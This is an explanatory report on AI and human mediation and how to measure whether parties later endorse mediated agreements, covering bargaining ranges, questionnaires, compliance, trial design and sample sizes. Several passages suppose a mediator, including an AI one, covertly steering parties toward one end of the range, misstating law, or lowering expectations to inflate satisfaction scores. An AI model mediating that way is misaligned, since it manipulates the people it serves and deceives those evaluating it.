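# Do AI mediators reach agreements that the parties later endorse?

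## Mediation and the question of later endorsement

In mediation, a third person, the mediator, helps people in a dispute look for an agreement. Courts send small debt claims to mediation, divorcing couples use it to divide a house or their time with a child, and companies use it to stay out of court. The *United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation* (2018) says the mediator lacks "the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". Either party can leave without agreeing, and the mediation then ends in an impasse.

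An AI mediator is a system, usually a large language model, that does some or all of this work. Its settlement rate, the share of its conversations that end in a deal, is easy to measure. Later endorsement is harder to measure. It is a party's judgment, after living with an agreement for some time, perhaps a month or a year, that making it was right.

### Consent and command

*Mediation in Small Claims Court* (McEwen and Maiman, 1984) classifies ways of resolving disputes by whether the outcome rests on consent or command. Mediation rests on consent, as does negotiation, in which the parties bargain directly with each other. Arbitration and court judgments rest on command. In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker whose ruling binds them. A court's judgment is also binding, even if the loser never agreed to take part. The distinction applies to the process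 as well as the final terms, since negotiators must agree on what to discuss and in what order, while a judge can decide this for the parties.

Although the parties must reach agreement themselves, a mediator can help, partly because they have to explain the dispute to the mediator. As they go back over who promised what, they sometimes find that they disagree about less than they thought. A mediator can also suggest a figure, which spares each side the discomfort of conceding first, and can witness the promises made at the end. McEwen and Maiman add that skilled negotiators can do much of this for themselves, though even they get stuck when the dispute is their own.

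The distinction is less clear in practice. Judges urge people to settle in the corridor, and some mediators tell the parties who would win at trial. The freedom to refuse also ends at some point. In the Maine courts that McEwen and Maiman described, a judge reviewed each mediated agreement, and it became the court's judgment once approved. Elsewhere a signed agreement is usually a contract. A party who has second thoughts may therefore still have to pay, which is one reason to distinguish compliance (doing what the agreement requires) from endorsement.

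### What the mediator does in the room

Mediators work partly with everyone present and partly in caucuses, which are private meetings with one party. A mediator may caucus once to get past a difficult moment, or may keep the parties in separate rooms all day and carry offers back and forth. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports why working mediators use caucuses. They say that people will admit things in private that they would never admit in front of someone they distrust. They can also ask a party blunt questions, such as whether it could really pay the sum under discussion, without embarrassing anyone.

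The caucus works only if people trust the mediator to keep what they say confidential. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) is the main American code, adopted by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. Under it, a mediator may not pass on what a party said in private, directly or indirectly, unless that party consents. As a result, after a round of caucuses the mediator may know every party's limit, while each party knows only its own. McEwen and Maiman argued that shuttling between rooms reduces the parties' participation because less information flows between them.

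Mediators also differ in how much they say about the outcome. A facilitative mediator only guides the talk. An evaluative mediator gives opinions about the case, and often suggests terms. The labels come from the law professor Leonard Riskin, and a questionnaire for mediators in the periodical *Alternatives* quotes Riskin's descriptions of them. The evaluative mediator studies the documents and helps the parties see how a trial would probably go. The facilitative one wants them to be just as realistic, but gets there by asking questions and keeps assessments and proposals out of it, because the burden of decision should rest with the parties. (Riskin had a second scale as well, running from mediators who stick to the legal claim to those who ask what the parties need more broadly.)

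Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, objects that these labels rest on false assumptions and mislead both mediators and parties, and notes that Riskin has also criticised the framework. The labels are probably best treated as the ends of a scale along which a mediator can move within an afternoon. According to Garcia Ayala and colleagues, business and small-claims mediators tend to be more directive than those who handle divorces or workplace disputes.

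In this report, a facilitator, as distinct from a mediator, is a third party that guides a group's discussion, whether or not there is a dispute to settle.

### The builder and the homeowner

Suppose a builder bills a homeowner $6,000, and the homeowner, who thinks the work is poor, refuses to pay. The builder will accept no less than $3,000, and the homeowner will pay no more than $5,000. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before preferring no agreement. The bargaining range runs from $3,000 to $5,000. Any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no agreement, and a price at either end leaves neither worse off.

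If they settle at a price *p*, the builder gains *p* − 3,000 compared with walking away, and the homeowner gains 5,000 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $2,000. At $4,000, each gains $1,000. At $3,100, the builder gains $100 and the homeowner $1,900, and both still have a reason to sign.

The limits come mostly from what each party expects to happen otherwise, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints an account by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin of how a litigant gets from that alternative to a number. The litigant multiplies the sum at stake by the chance of winning it, then adjusts for the cost, strain and risk of a trial. If the builder sees a 70% chance of winning the full $6,000, the claim is worth $4,200 on average, and subtracting $1,200 for expense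 and trouble gives a limit of $3,000. The homeowner puts the builder's chance at 60%, so expects to lose $3,600 on average, and would pay another $1,400 to avoid the trial, which gives a limit of $5,000.

The builder and the homeowner are each a little optimistic about the same trial, which Korobkin regards as usual. If trials were free and nobody minded the risk, the builder would accept no less than $4,200, the homeowner would pay no more than $3,600, and there would be no range of settlements acceptable to both. The expense and risk of a trial create that range. If there is still no range, say because the homeowner will go no higher than $2,500, an impasse is the correct result. A mediator could then get a signature only by changing what one of them wants or believes, or by wearing one of them down.

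The limits can also move while the parties talk. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, warns against treating the alternative as a fixed exit that matters only once talks have failed. The alternative is better understood as everything that would follow from saying no today, which is sometimes more bargaining with the same person. New information can change what a party expects to follow, and much of what a party hears during a mediation comes from the mediator.

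So far the builder and the homeowner have argued about a single number, where a dollar more for one is a dollar less for the other. Joint gains are possible when there are several issues and the parties care about them differently. Mediators teach this with a parable, which Garcia Ayala and colleagues also retell: two people quarrel over an orange until someone asks why they want it and learns that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. Suppose the homeowner's shower leaks. The builder could fix it with $200 worth of time, while the homeowner would have to pay a stranger $900. If the builder fixes it and the price goes up by $500, the builder is $300 better off and the homeowner $400. This raises the amount they can share from $2,000 to $2,700 without either giving in to the other, but someone has to ask about the shower to find the gain.

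### Three kinds of machine mediator

The oldest kind is software that follows fixed rules. It belongs to online dispute resolution (ODR), the handling of disputes through software, with or without a human mediator or judge. In a simple version called blind bidding, each party secretly enters a figure, and if the figures overlap, the program sets the price at the midpoint. If a builder would accept $3,000 and the client would pay $5,000, honest entries produce a price of $4,000. The rule is crude and rewards bluffing, since the builder could get $4,750 by entering $4,500, although entering $5,100 would get the builder nothing. But both parties can read the rule beforehand and check afterwards that the program followed it.

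The newer kinds of AI mediator run on a large language model, a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what piece of text should come next. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, typically billions of them. Engineers train it on a vast quantity of writing, and after each guess an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Further training, often on people's ratings of sample answers, makes the program follow instructions and hold a conversation. The raters use their own discretion, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that the values raters pass on are inconsistent and sometimes in conflict. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. A business that offers one to the public can also give it standing instructions that users never see. Because no programmer wrote rules that determine each sentence, nobody can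 look up why the program proposed $3,800 and not $4,200. It may also propose something else if given the same dispute again.

One use for such a model is to mediate disputes. It reads what the builder and the homeowner write, may talk with each privately, softens an angry message before passing it on, asks about the shower, and suggests terms if its instructions allow. It may work alone or assist a human mediator. This use is closest to ordinary mediation, and the parties end up with an agreement that requires them to give something up.

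The other use is to have the model draft statements for a group. For example, forty residents of the builder's town might disagree about whether to allow building work on Sundays. Each writes an opinion, the model drafts a statement that it predicts most of them could accept, they criticise the draft, and the model revises it. This is closer to facilitation, since there may be no reservation values or money involved, and a resident who accepts the final wording usually takes on no obligation, unlike someone who agrees to pay $4,000. Good results with groups are therefore only indirect evidence about what would happen between the builder and the homeowner.

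### Why a signature is weak evidence

A signed agreement shows that both parties preferred the deal to no deal, given what they believed when they signed. But it shows this equally at $3,100 and at $4,000, and there are several ways to get a signature that the signer will later regret.

Parties may settle because they are tired. After five hours the builder accepts $3,100, mainly to go home, and by the next morning no longer thinks that was worth settling for $900 below the midpoint. Parties may also settle under pressure, as when the mediator keeps telling the homeowner that reasonable people settle, and the homeowner signs at $4,900. McEwen and Maiman accept that people sometimes agree grudgingly and that weaker parties sometimes simply give in. They still call it consent, because the party could have refused, however hard that would have been. Their practical test is whether parties in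 a given forum do in fact turn down tentative deals. This is a sensible test of whether parties can refuse, but it was never meant to show whether those who agreed were wise to do so.

The professional code of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution requires that each party make "free and informed choices", which is more than being free to leave. Mediators may not undermine this requirement to raise settlement rates. The associations also concede that no mediator can personally guarantee that parties make such choices.

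It is harder to ensure that an agreement is informed than that it is voluntary. If the mediator wrongly says that local judges nearly always side with homeowners, and the builder's estimate of winning drops from 70% to 40%, the value of going to court drops from $3,000 to $1,200, and a price of $2,000 looks like a good offer. The builder then signs willingly, on terms that were previously outside the bargaining range. In *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), the American Bar Association explained that such statements do more harm coming from a mediator than from an opponent, because people expect an opponent to exaggerate and discount for it, but have no such reason to be on guard against a neutral. A lawyer who mediates may therefore not claim, knowing it to be false, that an offer is the best the other side will make. The lawyer also may not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best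 interest, but may give an opinion on how a court would probably rule.

A mediator can also favor one party without saying anything false. Suppose it learns both parties' limits in caucus, proposes $3,300 and calls the figure workable, and both accept. Compared with their limits, the homeowner has gained $1,700 and the builder $300. Nobody was tired or misinformed about the law, and the price is within the range both would accept, but the mediator chose which end of that range they reached. If it did so deliberately and without telling them, that is covert steering. The law offers some protection in a few cases. Under the convention that the UN General Assembly adopted, a court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator hid grounds for doubting its impartiality and the party would not otherwise have signed. But the convention covers international commercial disputes and excludes consumers'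 household contracts, so it would not help this builder.

Asking the builder six months later may not help either. The builder will probably feel cheated after learning that the homeowner was ready to pay $5,000, but may otherwise still call $3,300 a fair price. Later endorsement is better evidence than a signature, but it depends on what the parties have learned since. Later regret can also mislead, since a homeowner who paid a fair $4,000 may regret it after a neighbour takes the same builder to court and wins.

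## How to measure whether parties stand by an agreement

Suppose the builder and the homeowner settle at $4,000, and the homeowner has three months to pay. A researcher can record that they signed, give them a questionnaire right after, and call them six months later to ask whether they would sign again. The researcher can also find out whether the homeowner paid, and check the court file after a year to see whether either party returned to court. These measures can easily give different results, because a homeowner may pay on time but resent the agreement, or leave happy with it and still be back in court within months.

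### Acceptance and refusal

Acceptance is the easiest of these to record. The record is also complete, because researchers haven't yet lost contact with any of the parties. But people also sign when they are tired, pressured or misinformed, so acceptance doesn't guarantee that they will stand by the agreement later.

McEwen and Maiman's test is whether parties do reject tentative deals. Applying it requires a log of every proposal and each party's answer, which an AI mediator that works by text already produces.

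How to interpret a refusal rate depends on what the parties lose by refusing. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had an AI suggest better terms to pairs who had already agreed on the sale of a web domain. In 10 of 75 pairs, at least one person refused. A pair that refused kept its original deal, so the 65 pairs who accepted probably liked the new terms. The same rate among tenants facing eviction that afternoon would be much weaker evidence of consent.

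Role-plays allow a sharper check because the researcher sets each party's limit. For example, the mediator can offer $2,500 to some participants playing builders who were told to accept no less than $3,000. If many of them sign, acceptance in that setting is very weak evidence that parties endorse an agreement.

### Satisfaction on the day

The Subjective Value Inventory, introduced in *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006), is probably the most carefully built questionnaire for the end of a negotiation. The researchers first asked 103 people (students, members of the public and working negotiators) what had mattered to them in their own negotiations. Half never mentioned the tangible terms. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation scholars sorted into four groups. Curhan and his colleagues then kept the best four questions for each group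 from a long list of drafts.

| Part of the inventory | What its four questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Satisfaction with one's own terms; the balance between the two sides; a sense of having lost; whether the terms fit an outside standard, such as the law or industry practice |
| Self | Losing face; acting on one's principles; feeling more or less competent as a negotiator; behaving appropriately |
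| Process | Whether the other side considered one's wishes; whether it listened; fairness; how easy it was to reach agreement |
| Relationship | Overall impression of the other side; trust; satisfaction with the relationship; whether there is a foundation for a future one |

People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 7. When a high answer is bad, as with a question about losing face, the researcher reverses the score, so a 2 counts as a 6.

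To test the inventory, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu had 104 business students negotiate a sale of recycling equipment in which every term carried points. Students' feelings about the outcome correlated only weakly (0.25) with the points they won, which accounted for about 6% of the variation in those feelings. The inventory's other three parts did not correlate with the points. These results make sense because negotiators rarely find out what the other side would have accepted.

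The feelings did last, though. When the students ranked their former opponents weeks later as possible teammates for a graded exercise, their inventory scores predicted whom they wanted, but their points did not. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009), people who felt better about negotiating their job offers were more satisfied with their pay and their job a year later and less inclined to leave, while the economic terms they had won made no apparent difference. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated twice, and those who felt better after the first round got better results in the second.

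So same-day answers help somewhat to predict what happens later. Most of what they predict is about the relationship, however, and the builder and the homeowner may never deal with each other again. The job-offer result could also arise because decent employers are pleasant both to negotiate with and to work for. None of the sixteen questions mentions a mediator, so researchers testing mediators need to add questions about them.

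A more serious problem is that satisfaction depends on what people expected. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu cite experiments in which negotiators who aimed higher got better terms but were less happy with them. A mediator could raise satisfaction by lowering expectations. If it spent an hour persuading the builder to expect only $3,000, the builder would be pleased with $3,300, and the mediator would score well on a same-day questionnaire.

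Experiments with AI mediators have mostly stopped once the parties reach an agreement. Yang and Nyarko asked their questions as soon as the final terms were fixed, and they suggest that future work test the later value of those terms.

### "Would you sign it again?"

The direct way to measure later endorsement is to ask the parties some time after they sign. Almost everyone would like better terms, so the question should distinguish a builder who wishes the price had been $500 higher from one who wishes the case had gone to trial. It should ask whether, knowing what they know now, they would sign the same agreement again or would rather have had no agreement.

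Even then, a party can regret a sensible agreement. The builder had a 70% chance of winning at trial, and a trial was worth $3,000 on average, so a $4,000 settlement was the better choice by $1,000. But if the builder could see the verdict that the trial would have produced, 70% of the time it would be a win worth $4,800 after the expense and trouble, and the builder would regret settling.

Luck can also make a bad agreement look good. If the builder takes $3,100 in cash and the homeowner goes bankrupt a month later, accepting so little looks shrewd. Also asking parties whether signing was right given what they knew at the time partly addresses this, though people are not very good at setting aside what they have since learned. Randomly assigning disputes to the two mediators helps more, because good and bad luck should then fall about equally on both. Luck still makes the comparison less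 precise, but it should not favour either mediator. Because some agreements will turn out badly by chance, nobody should expect 100% endorsement, even for an excellent mediator.

People also tend to justify what they have already done, which raises endorsement. A builder who has told the family that $3,300 was a good price has a reason to keep believing it. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the mediator may affect how strong it is. Someone who felt free when signing has more reason to defend the choice than someone who felt pushed and can blame the mediator. If that is right, a mediator that steers people without their noticing could earn higher endorsement than one that pressures them openly.

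A contented party may also never have examined the deal closely. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu cite research in which people usually didn't imagine how things could have gone differently until something had gone wrong. In a role-play, the researcher can prompt a party to reconsider by revealing the other side's limit and then asking again. A builder who would still sign at $3,300 after learning that the homeowner would have paid $5,000 has given a much stronger endorsement. In real disputes, the mediator's duty of confidentiality rules this out unless both parties agree to it beforehand.

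People's priorities can also change within an hour. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked people playing the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey to divide 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each, both before and after the dispute. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.58. A researcher who scores an agreement against the priorities a party stated at the start may therefore be using priorities the party no longer has.

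### Compliance and return to court

Compliance is a useful measure because it concerns what people did, and it is fairly easy to check when the obligation is to pay money. McEwen and Maiman mostly relied on the plaintiff's word about whether the defendant had paid all, some or none of the sum. When they had answers from both sides, the two matched in 91% of cases. Vaguer obligations are harder to check. In the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' study of small civil cases, *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016), people rated their own follow-through 4.66 out of 5 on average and the other side's 3.66. The two averages can hardly both be right, so a researcher should ask both sides.

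Measured compliance also depends on when the parties are interviewed. In Maine, the share of mediated debts paid in full rose from 73% at a first interview, one or two months after the hearing, to 81% at a second interview several months later. McEwen and Maiman called back only about debts that were still open, so the figure could only rise. That is reasonable for debts, but an arrangement about children can work for three months and then collapse, so researchers studying those arrangements need to call everyone a second time.

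Compliance is an incomplete measure of endorsement because it mostly concerns the party who owes something. A builder who settles with a homeowner for $3,100 only has to receive the money, and can regret the deal even when the record shows full compliance. Conversely, a homeowner who still thinks the deal was fair may lose a job and be unable to pay.

Return to court is the last measure to be taken and the easiest to collect, since a researcher can read the court file without tracking down the parties. The Maryland researchers checked after twelve months for any filing to enforce, appeal or reopen the outcome. A creditor who asks the court to take a debtor's wages usually still wants the agreement, and may endorse it more firmly than anyone, while a motion to cancel the agreement is much better evidence of regret. Counting all these filings together measures durability, meaning whether the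 agreement has stayed in force undisturbed. To measure endorsement, researchers need to split the count by who filed and what they wanted. The absence of a filing isn't clear evidence of endorsement either, because many people who regret a settlement have no legal ground to attack it, or decide that another day in court isn't worth it.

### Which disputes to count

A researcher could give an AI mediator and a human mediator 200 similar disputes each, then ask the parties six months later whether they would sign the same agreement again.

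| | AI mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 200 | 200 |
| Settled | 140 | 110 |
| Endorsed at six months | 98 | 90 |
| Endorsed, as a share of settled disputes | 70% | 82% |
| Endorsed, as a share of all disputes | 49% | 45% |

The human mediator has the higher endorsement rate as a percentage of agreements, but the AI mediator has the higher rate as a percentage of disputes. Both percentages are correct, so a mediators' association could quote the first and an AI vendor the second.

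Whether the AI or the human is the better mediator depends on how bad it is to regret an agreement. The AI produced 98 agreements that the parties endorse and 42 that they regret, and the human produced 90 and 20. If an endorsed agreement counts as +1, an impasse as 0 and a regretted agreement as −*c*, the AI scores 98 − 42*c* and the human 90 − 20*c*. The AI scores higher only if *c* is below 8/22, or about 0.36. So if a regretted agreement does at least half as much harm as an endorsed one does good, the human is the better mediator. Counting every impasse as 0 is crude, because an impasse leads some parties to a ruinous court case, while for others the claim is quietly dropped. Researchers should therefore also call the people who did not settle, and ask how the dispute ended and whether they are glad they held out.

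The AI could have a lower endorsement rate than the human mediator (70% against 82%) without making worse agreements, even if disputes were assigned at random. Random assignment makes the two sets of 200 disputes similar, but the mediators influence which ones settle, so the AI's 140 settled disputes may differ from the human's 110. For example, the AI might have settled 110 disputes like the human's, with the same 90 endorsements, plus 30 harder ones in which 8 pairs of parties later endorsed the agreement. That gives 98 endorsements out of 140, as in the table, even though the AI served parties no worse in the kind of dispute the human could settle.

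Or perhaps the AI did worse on those 110 disputes and better on the rest. If it settled every dispute that the human would have settled, between 0 and 30 of its 98 endorsements came from the 30 extra disputes. Its endorsement rate on the shared 110 was then between 62% and 89%, compared with the human's 82%, and the data alone cannot narrow that range.

The comparison across all 200 disputes avoids this problem and should be the main result, with the share among settled disputes reported next to it. Yang and Nyarko also analysed only the people who reached agreement, 319 of 344. This probably mattered less in their study, because their AI came in after the first deal and had little chance to affect who made one.

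Researchers can count either the share of parties who endorse their agreement or the share of agreements that both parties endorse. If 84% of builders and 84% of homeowners would sign again, the share of agreements that both would sign again could be anything from 68% to 84%. The second, stricter count seems right because mediation is supposed to work for both sides.

### Designing a trial

The trial's conclusions depend first on what the AI is compared with. An arm with no mediator shows whether the AI adds anything to what the parties would achieve by themselves. Hale and Gratch included such an arm and another with human novices, who were online crowd workers given a short list of instructions. Outperforming novices is useful evidence, but a court considering replacing its professional mediators needs a comparison with those professionals. If a court has no mediators to replace, the fair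 comparison is with whatever happens to the disputes now.

Parties in an arm with no mediator also get less attention, which weakens the comparison. Yang and Nyarko concede that some of the satisfaction they measured may have come from the AI's private interview, since the comparison group had nothing like it. Adding an arm in which the AI interviews people but proposes nothing would separate the effect of the interview from the effect of the proposals. The human arm also needs a fair number of mediators, because if three people handle every case, the trial compares the AI only with those three. Researchers also have to fix the AI model's version and instructions in advance, or they may end up testing two different mediators as if they were one.

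A computer should assign each dispute at random, with both parties in the same group, after they have agreed to take part and before anyone knows which mediator they will get. The courts in Maine did not assign cases this way, so McEwen and Maiman had to spend several pages arguing that it made little difference. The Maryland researchers drew their comparison cases from days when no mediator was on duty. This is better than using people who had turned mediation down, but the two groups still differed in income, age and attitude. Each dispute should stay in its assigned group for the analysis, even if a party withdraws after learning that the mediator is an AI.

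Revealing who was an AI only after the questions are over, as Hale and Gratch did, keeps prejudice for or against machines out of the answers. Such labels can have a large effect. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI offered the human-labelled opponent about 3.3 points in their opening proposal and the AI-labelled opponent about 2.4. Those opponents were competing with the players for the same points. A mediator is not, so labelling it an AI may not have the same effect.

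When a trial measures later endorsement, it seems better to tell everyone at the start whether their mediator is an AI. A party who discovers in month four that the sympathetic mediator was a program may change their mind about the whole agreement, and a court would have to tell people anyway. The trial will then measure the combined effect of the mediator and the label. A researcher who wants to separate the two effects can run a role-play, telling half the participants with each kind of mediator that they have the other kind.

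The follow-up date should fall after the main payments are due and be the same in every arm. Keeping to that date can be hard. The Maryland researchers planned to call after three months, but the calls came two to eleven months after the hearing. They also reached only 166 of 461 people (36%), though they offered $10 and gave up only after five failed attempts.

Drop-out on that scale can hide the effect researchers are trying to measure. If they reach the parties to 50 of the AI's 140 agreements and 35 of those are endorsed, the rate is 70%. The true rate would be 89% if all the missing agreements were endorsed too, and 25% if none were. Both extremes are unlikely, but researchers are looking for a difference of perhaps ten points, and people who feel cheated may be more or less likely than others to answer the phone. Drop-out is worst when it differs between the arms, for instance because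 parties feel they owe a favour to a human mediator they met but not to a program. Collecting several contact details at the start and paying parties properly for the call would both help reduce drop-out.

### How many agreements a trial needs

Suppose the true endorsement rates among settled disputes are 70% with one mediator and 80% with the other. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (this second figure is the trial's *power*). Those two choices enter the formula as 1.96 and 0.84. The number of agreements needed in each arm is then

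*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

If follow-up matches the Maryland rate of 36%, each arm needs about 800 agreements (290 ÷ 0.36). If a mediator settles 55% of disputes, each arm has to start with nearly 1,500 disputes.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that one call is enough to tell whether an agreement is endorsed. If both parties have to answer, and reaching one makes it no easier to reach the other, researchers will hear from both sides in only 13% of agreements (0.36 × 0.36), and each arm will need more than 2,200 agreements. Counting the two parties as separate people does not solve the problem, because the builder and the homeowner are judging the same deal and their answers are likely to be related.

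Comparing endorsement across all disputes requires an even larger trial if the gap is small. A trial would need about 2,400 disputes per arm to distinguish the table's 49% from its 45%, assuming no parties are lost to follow-up. With 200 per arm, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Experiments so far have been much smaller. Hale and Gratch had 164 people play the seller across three arms. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared an AI with human mediators in preparing 38 students for a simulated quarrel between roommates, 20 with the AI and 18 with a human. The students answered questions just before and just after an eight-to-ten-minute talk. With about 20 agreements per arm and no one lost to follow-up, a trial could reliably distinguish 40% endorsement from 80%, but not a much smaller difference.

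## What makes human mediation end in a settlement

About half of court mediations end in a settlement, but programmes differ widely. The most detailed figures are for general civil cases, which are ordinary lawsuits too large for small claims court. *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2002) covers 1,730 cases in nine Ohio courts, using questionnaires from mediators, parties and lawyers. About two-thirds of the cases were over car accidents or other injuries. Of the cases that reached a mediation session, 45% settled in full. Most other American civil programmes the paper reviews settled between 34% and 63% of cases, though one court settled only 21% and several in Texas reported 80% or more.

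Small claims seem to settle at similar rates. *Small Claims*, a set of study summaries from the Resolution Systems Institute, a Chicago organisation that works on court mediation, gives a settlement rate of 48% for San Mateo, California, and figures for an Ontario court that work out at 58%. In Maryland, where volunteers mediate small civil cases on the day of trial, Denihan and Fontanella put the rate at 50% to 60%. For family disputes, the institute gives 70% for San Mateo's newly opened family programme but 34% for a Georgia programme that handled mostly family cases.

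These rates don't show how many trials mediation prevented, because most lawsuits settle anyway. Some of the Ohio courts chose cases for mediation at random. Eventually, 96% of the mediation group and 94% of the other group settled or were dismissed, and Wissler found no difference in how long the cases took. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* pooled 20 comparisons and found that mediation raised settlement a little on average (an effect size of 0.11, where 0 means no effect). So an AI mediator that settles 45% of its cases may have changed the outcome of very few of them.

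### What the case contributes

Cases settle much more often when the defendant admits owing something. In Neil Vidmar's study of 180 Ontario small claims, which Resolution Systems Institute summarises, 43% of cases settled when defendants denied owing anything, 69% when they admitted part of the debt, and 89% when they admitted all of it. If the homeowner concedes that the builder's work is worth $3,000, the two have only the other $3,000 of the bill left to argue about.

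Cases often settle even when the parties' opening demands are far apart. The Ohio mediators rated the opening positions as far apart in 85% of cases, and nearly half of all cases still settled. The parties' expectations of a trial seem to matter more. When a case failed to settle, the mediators blamed a serious disagreement about its value 59% of the time, unresolved facts 35%, and an unreasonable party only 21%. This is consistent with optimism about a trial narrowing the bargaining range, though mediators have some reason to blame the case rather than themselves.

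Waiting to mediate can help or hurt the chance of settlement. Missing information was a reason for failure in a quarter of the unsettled Ohio cases, which is an argument for waiting. But five of the Ohio courts, which ran year-round pilot programmes, typically mediated eight months after filing and settled 54% of cases, while the four that saved cases for an annual or twice-yearly "Settlement Week" typically mediated after ten and a half months and settled 34%. The year-round courts also had longer sessions, more defendants attending, and salaried mediators with over forty hours of training, while most of the Settlement Week volunteers had fewer than seven. Wissler notes that any of these differences could explain the gap.

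Compulsory mediation tends to settle fewer cases than voluntary mediation. Resolution Systems Institute summarises a comparison covering 124 small claims and 610 larger civil cases that found this difference. People ordered into mediation felt no more pressure to settle than volunteers did, but fewer of them were satisfied or thought the process fair. The Department of Justice Canada figures also show a smaller average effect on settlement for court-ordered programmes (0.08) than for voluntary ones (0.14). People who volunteer for mediation probably want to settle already, so a court that tests an AI mediator on volunteers should expect a lower settlement rate if it later makes the service compulsory.

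### What the mediator contributes

A task force of the American Bar Association gathered 47 studies that linked mediators' actions to later outcomes. In *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, Wissler (2017) found that no technique had the same effect across the studies, and that "no effect" was often the most common result. All 47 studies examined in-person mediation, so they are only indirect evidence about an AI that mediates by text.

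The table shows how many studies reported each result. A study with mixed results appears in more than one column. The settlement columns also include a few related outcomes, such as later court filings.

| Technique | Settlement: worse | No effect | Better | Parties' views: worse | No effect | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building rapport, showing empathy, praising | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
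| Drawing out the parties' own proposals | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Suggesting options | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Recommending a particular settlement | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Giving opinions about the case | 1 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pressing the parties | 5 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Caucusing during the mediation | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The counts give a small study the same weight as a large one, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. But the counts are still useful for comparing effects on settlement with effects on the parties' views. Pressing, for example, helped settlement in 11 studies but improved the parties' views in only one.

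Mediators **build rapport** by listening, showing concern for each party's position and trying to win their trust. In community disputes, mediators who showed more empathy settled more cases, and the parties were more satisfied with the session and the outcome. Studies of general civil and labour disputes found no link between empathy and settlement. The purpose of any meetings held before the mediation also seems to matter. When mediators met each side to build trust, settlement rates rose and the parties were in less conflict afterwards. When they used the meetings to persuade the parties to accept a proposal, settlement rates stayed the same in one study and fell in another.

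Mediators **draw out proposals** by asking what would solve the problem, summing up the ideas and checking how each party feels about them. The task force found no study in which this did harm, but it had only a handful of relevant studies, two of them from Maryland.

**Offering opinions and figures.** In the Ohio courts Wissler studied, mediators suggested possible terms in 69% of cases and recommended a particular settlement in 28%. One mediator recommended a settlement in 88% of cases and another in fewer than 3%. Cases were more likely to settle when the mediator recommended a settlement, but the parties then thought the process less fair and felt more pressured. Cases were also more likely to settle when the mediator assessed the legal merits for the parties, who then thought the process fairer and felt no extra pressure. Perhaps people feel pushed by a recommended figure but treat an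 assessment as information. If so, an AI mediator might do better to explain how a court would probably see the builder's claim than to recommend settling for $4,000.

In Ohio, mediators who suggested options were no more or less likely to settle cases, though the parties felt more pressured. The task force also reviewed a study of four other courts. Mediators there who told the parties what the case was worth settled more cases in one court and fewer in another, with no difference in the other two.

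Some mediators press the parties to settle, for example by urging concessions, calling a party's position unrealistic or threatening to end the session. In one study of labour disputes, more aggressive mediators resolved more issues and got more settlements. In general civil cases, pressing led to more settlements than staying neutral but fewer than a balanced evaluation of both sides' cases. Parties were most satisfied when the mediator stayed neutral. In a study of several kinds of dispute, pressing was associated with more settlements when the parties were very hostile and fewer when they were not.

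Caucusing was associated with more settlements in labour disputes, where the mediator carried messages between union and management. The task force found no such benefit in other kinds of dispute. Several studies linked caucusing to worse relations between the parties or less favourable views of the mediation.

### Why hard cases distort the comparison

In a study of community mediation, mediators who pressed harder got fewer settlements. The researchers thought the parties' stubbornness was a more likely cause than the pressing itself, since mediators press people who won't compromise, and those people often don't settle.

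This can make an effective technique look harmful. Suppose a mediator handles 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones, and pressing raises the chance of settlement by ten percentage points in both groups. The mediator presses in 20 of the easy disputes and 80 of the hard ones.

| | Settled when pressed | Settled when not pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Hard disputes | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
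| All disputes | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that pressing lowers the settlement rate by 20 points. Researchers could make the same mistake about the parties' feelings, because people in hard disputes are probably less happy with mediation whatever the mediator does, and a researcher may attribute their unhappiness to pressing.

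The bias can also make a technique look more effective than it is. The task force discusses an employment mediator who would propose terms that both sides might accept, and each side would answer in confidence. Cases with such a proposal settled more often, but the mediator made none when the parties were very far apart, so this group excluded some of the cases least likely to settle.

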